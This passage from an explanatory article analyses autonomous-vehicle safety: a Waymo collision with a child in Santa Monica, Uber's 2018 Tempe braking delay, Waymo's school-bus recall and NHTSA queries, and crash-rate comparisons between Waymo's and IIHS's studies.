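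The calculation doesn't show who was at fault either. We know 15.9 mph would have been slow enough only because we know where the girl came out. If the car had been 1 m closer when she appeared, it would have needed to be going about 14 mph or less. Before she appeared, a reasonable speed depended on how likely a child was to step out and what the car could detect. Legal fault also depends on the rules for drivers and pedestrians, and 17 mph was well below the posted limit.

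Missy Cummings told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. If the cameras had a view of her getting out of the vehicle, the Waymo had a much stronger reason to slow down than if she was completely hidden. A record of its speed would also help explain why it was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It may have been holding back because of the queue, or it may still have been speeding up after its turn.

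### The delayed braking in Tempe

A fast response like the one in Santa Monica requires a system that is allowed to brake as soon as it detects danger, and Uber's test vehicles in 2018 were not allowed to do this. On 18 March of that year, one of them, with a safety driver on board, killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash among its completed cases.

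The NTSB found that Uber had programmed its software to wait one second before braking after it detected an emergency, to limit false alarms. The delay was meant to allow time for the software to check the hazard or for the safety driver to take over, but the driver had been looking at a phone.

At 40 mph, a vehicle travels about 18 m in one second. Even at low speed, a one-second delay can remove all the benefit of braking. By the calculation above, the Waymo car in Santa Monica was less than 5 m from the girl when she appeared. With an extra second's delay, it would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

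Uber had good reason to limit false alarms, but for a full second its system responded to a real emergency the same way it responded to a false alarm. A system that slowed gently while it checked the hazard would have lost less time in a real emergency, though it would sometimes have slowed unnecessarily. The lack of urgency in this case came from a rule that engineers chose, so designed rules do not always make a vehicle more cautious than learned ones.

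### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

In Texas and many other places, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The rule applies whether or not the driver can see a child, so it requires caution even when no hazard is visible.

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them while the buses' signals were still on. Waymo explained why in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This had caused no such problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and move off to clear the way.

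A change to one part of the system therefore made an older feature dangerous. The feature had a sensible purpose, but it depended on a prediction and could override a more important rule. After Waymo's fix, the car no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for the bus.

Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the fault and said the fault had caused no collisions. But the violations were dangerous. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one of 19 that the Austin school district documented, in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

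The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Koopman says that Waymo refused. Stopping at those times would have meant fewer trips for Waymo, but it would have protected children while engineers checked that the fix worked.

It didn't end the violations. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

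The car had been more cautious than the traffic around it until a person answered its request for help incorrectly. The request was reasonable if the system was uncertain, but staying stopped would have been safer than relying on one reply. A fixed rule could have kept the car stopped until its own sensors detected that the bus's signals were off. That rule might have left the car stuck behind a bus with a broken stop arm, so engineers would still have needed a way for a person to release it.

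On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and was still open in late November.

This shows that violations continued, but not that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose there were five violations a month for two months, then 1.5 a month for eight school months. Twelve of the 22 violations would come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. NHTSA's notice doesn't give the number of incidents or the mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how much the violation rate changed.

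Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. Koopman notes that most of the early reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras that record violations, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

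According to Koopman, Waymo has said that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses even before the fix. He estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse, but doesn't show his calculation. Settling this would require comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass the same buses, as a share of the times they meet one with its signals on.

### What the crash rates add

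A few alarming cases can't show whether a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's own comparison covers 170.7 million miles without a human driver, up to December 2025. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had over that distance.

In a separate comparison, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded IIHS read the companies' crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. They used Waymo's mileage figures because no independent ones exist. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. There were too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to draw a conclusion about them.

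| | Waymo's comparison | Teoh and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crashes at the human rate | 66 | about 4 |
| Pedestrian crashes by Waymo's cars | 5 | 1 |
| Cyclist crashes at the human rate | 46 | about 2.5 |
| Cyclist crashes by Waymo's cars | 7 | 3 |

For pedestrians, the IIHS results are compatible with anything from 97% fewer crashes than human drivers to 69% more. For cyclists, the range runs from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many. These ranges are consistent with Waymo's results but too wide to confirm them.

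Waymo's human benchmark also has about 4.6 times as many pedestrian crashes per mile as the IIHS one, even though Waymo counts only crashes with injuries. Waymo adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which multiplies its benchmark rate by about 1.5. It also adjusts for its cars driving more in areas where crashes are common, such as dense city streets, while Teoh and colleagues used average rates for whole urban areas.

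Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but its percentages depend heavily on them. At the IIHS human rates, we would expect about 14 pedestrian crashes and 9 cyclist crashes over Waymo's 170.7 million miles. Waymo had 5 pedestrian crashes and 7 cyclist crashes, which would be reductions of about 65% and 19%. This is a rough check, since the two studies define crashes differently and the IIHS rates probably understate the danger of the streets where Waymo drives. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians is still fairly good, but the size of the benefit for cyclists is much less certain.

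Even an accurate crash rate can't show whether a vehicle avoids crashes by slowing early or by braking fast. The counts also include crashes that the automated vehicle could have done little to prevent. In the IIHS study, which covered several companies, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 3 of 20 reportable collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and users of devices such as scooters. In the other 17, the person ran into the vehicle or the crash involved several vehicles.

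Neither study gives separate rates for children or school zones. The Santa Monica collision happened after both study periods, but adding it to Waymo's figures would only raise the pedestrian count from 5 to 6 and change the reduction from 92% to 91%. A car could be careless near schools at drop-off time and still have an excellent overall record, because it drives so few of its miles there.

Past mileage is also weaker evidence after a software change. Koopman argues that if the school-bus failures were new in autumn 2025, the earlier miles didn't predict how the new software would behave around buses. Waymo's recall notice supports him, because the fault it describes appeared only with the August release.

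Crash rates leave out near misses, and witnesses may disagree about whether one happened. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell in a crosswalk in San Francisco's Noe Valley as a Waymo car was pulling away from a stop sign. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the girl's father put himself and her stroller in front of the car, which stopped about 13 feet away. He thinks he saved her. Waymo says its sensors had detected them and the car had stopped before he moved. A timed recording of the car's speed and the father's position could resolve the disagreement.

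Teoh and colleagues also warn that crashing less often than human drivers doesn't make a vehicle "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### Was it a learned cost or a designed rule?

NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the information needed to explain the car's speed in the Santa Monica collision. It asked how the cars identify school zones, how they detect and classify children and groups of children, and what decisions led to the collision. It also requested video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions of where other road users would go. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but leaves the answers blank.

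Without them, several explanations fit the 17 mph speed. The system may have predicted that a child was very unlikely to come out of the queue. It may have predicted a high enough chance to warrant a lower speed, but used a learned objective that gave too much weight to progress. Or engineers may have set a lower speed only for the mapped 15 mph zone, which the car had just left. The respective remedies would be better predictions, a larger penalty for endangering people, or a wider zone.

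Waymo could test these explanations by replaying the drive in simulation. If moving the end of the 15 mph zone 100 feet farther north made the car slow down, the posted limit was controlling its speed. If removing the queue of stopped vehicles made the car go faster, the queue was already causing some caution. Engineers would then have to look inside the system to tell whether that caution came from training or from a rule, since both could produce the same speed.

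Outsiders can learn more from the school-bus recall, but part of the cause is still unclear. Waymo says it designed the feature that avoids blocking buses, and that a new prediction method triggered it at the wrong time. Waymo doesn't say whether the new method was learned, or how the system weighed clearing the way against staying stopped. Koopman says he would expect a system trained end to end to have trouble with rare situations and unusual rules, but that he doesn't know the root cause. At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause, the remote worker's mistake in Austin.
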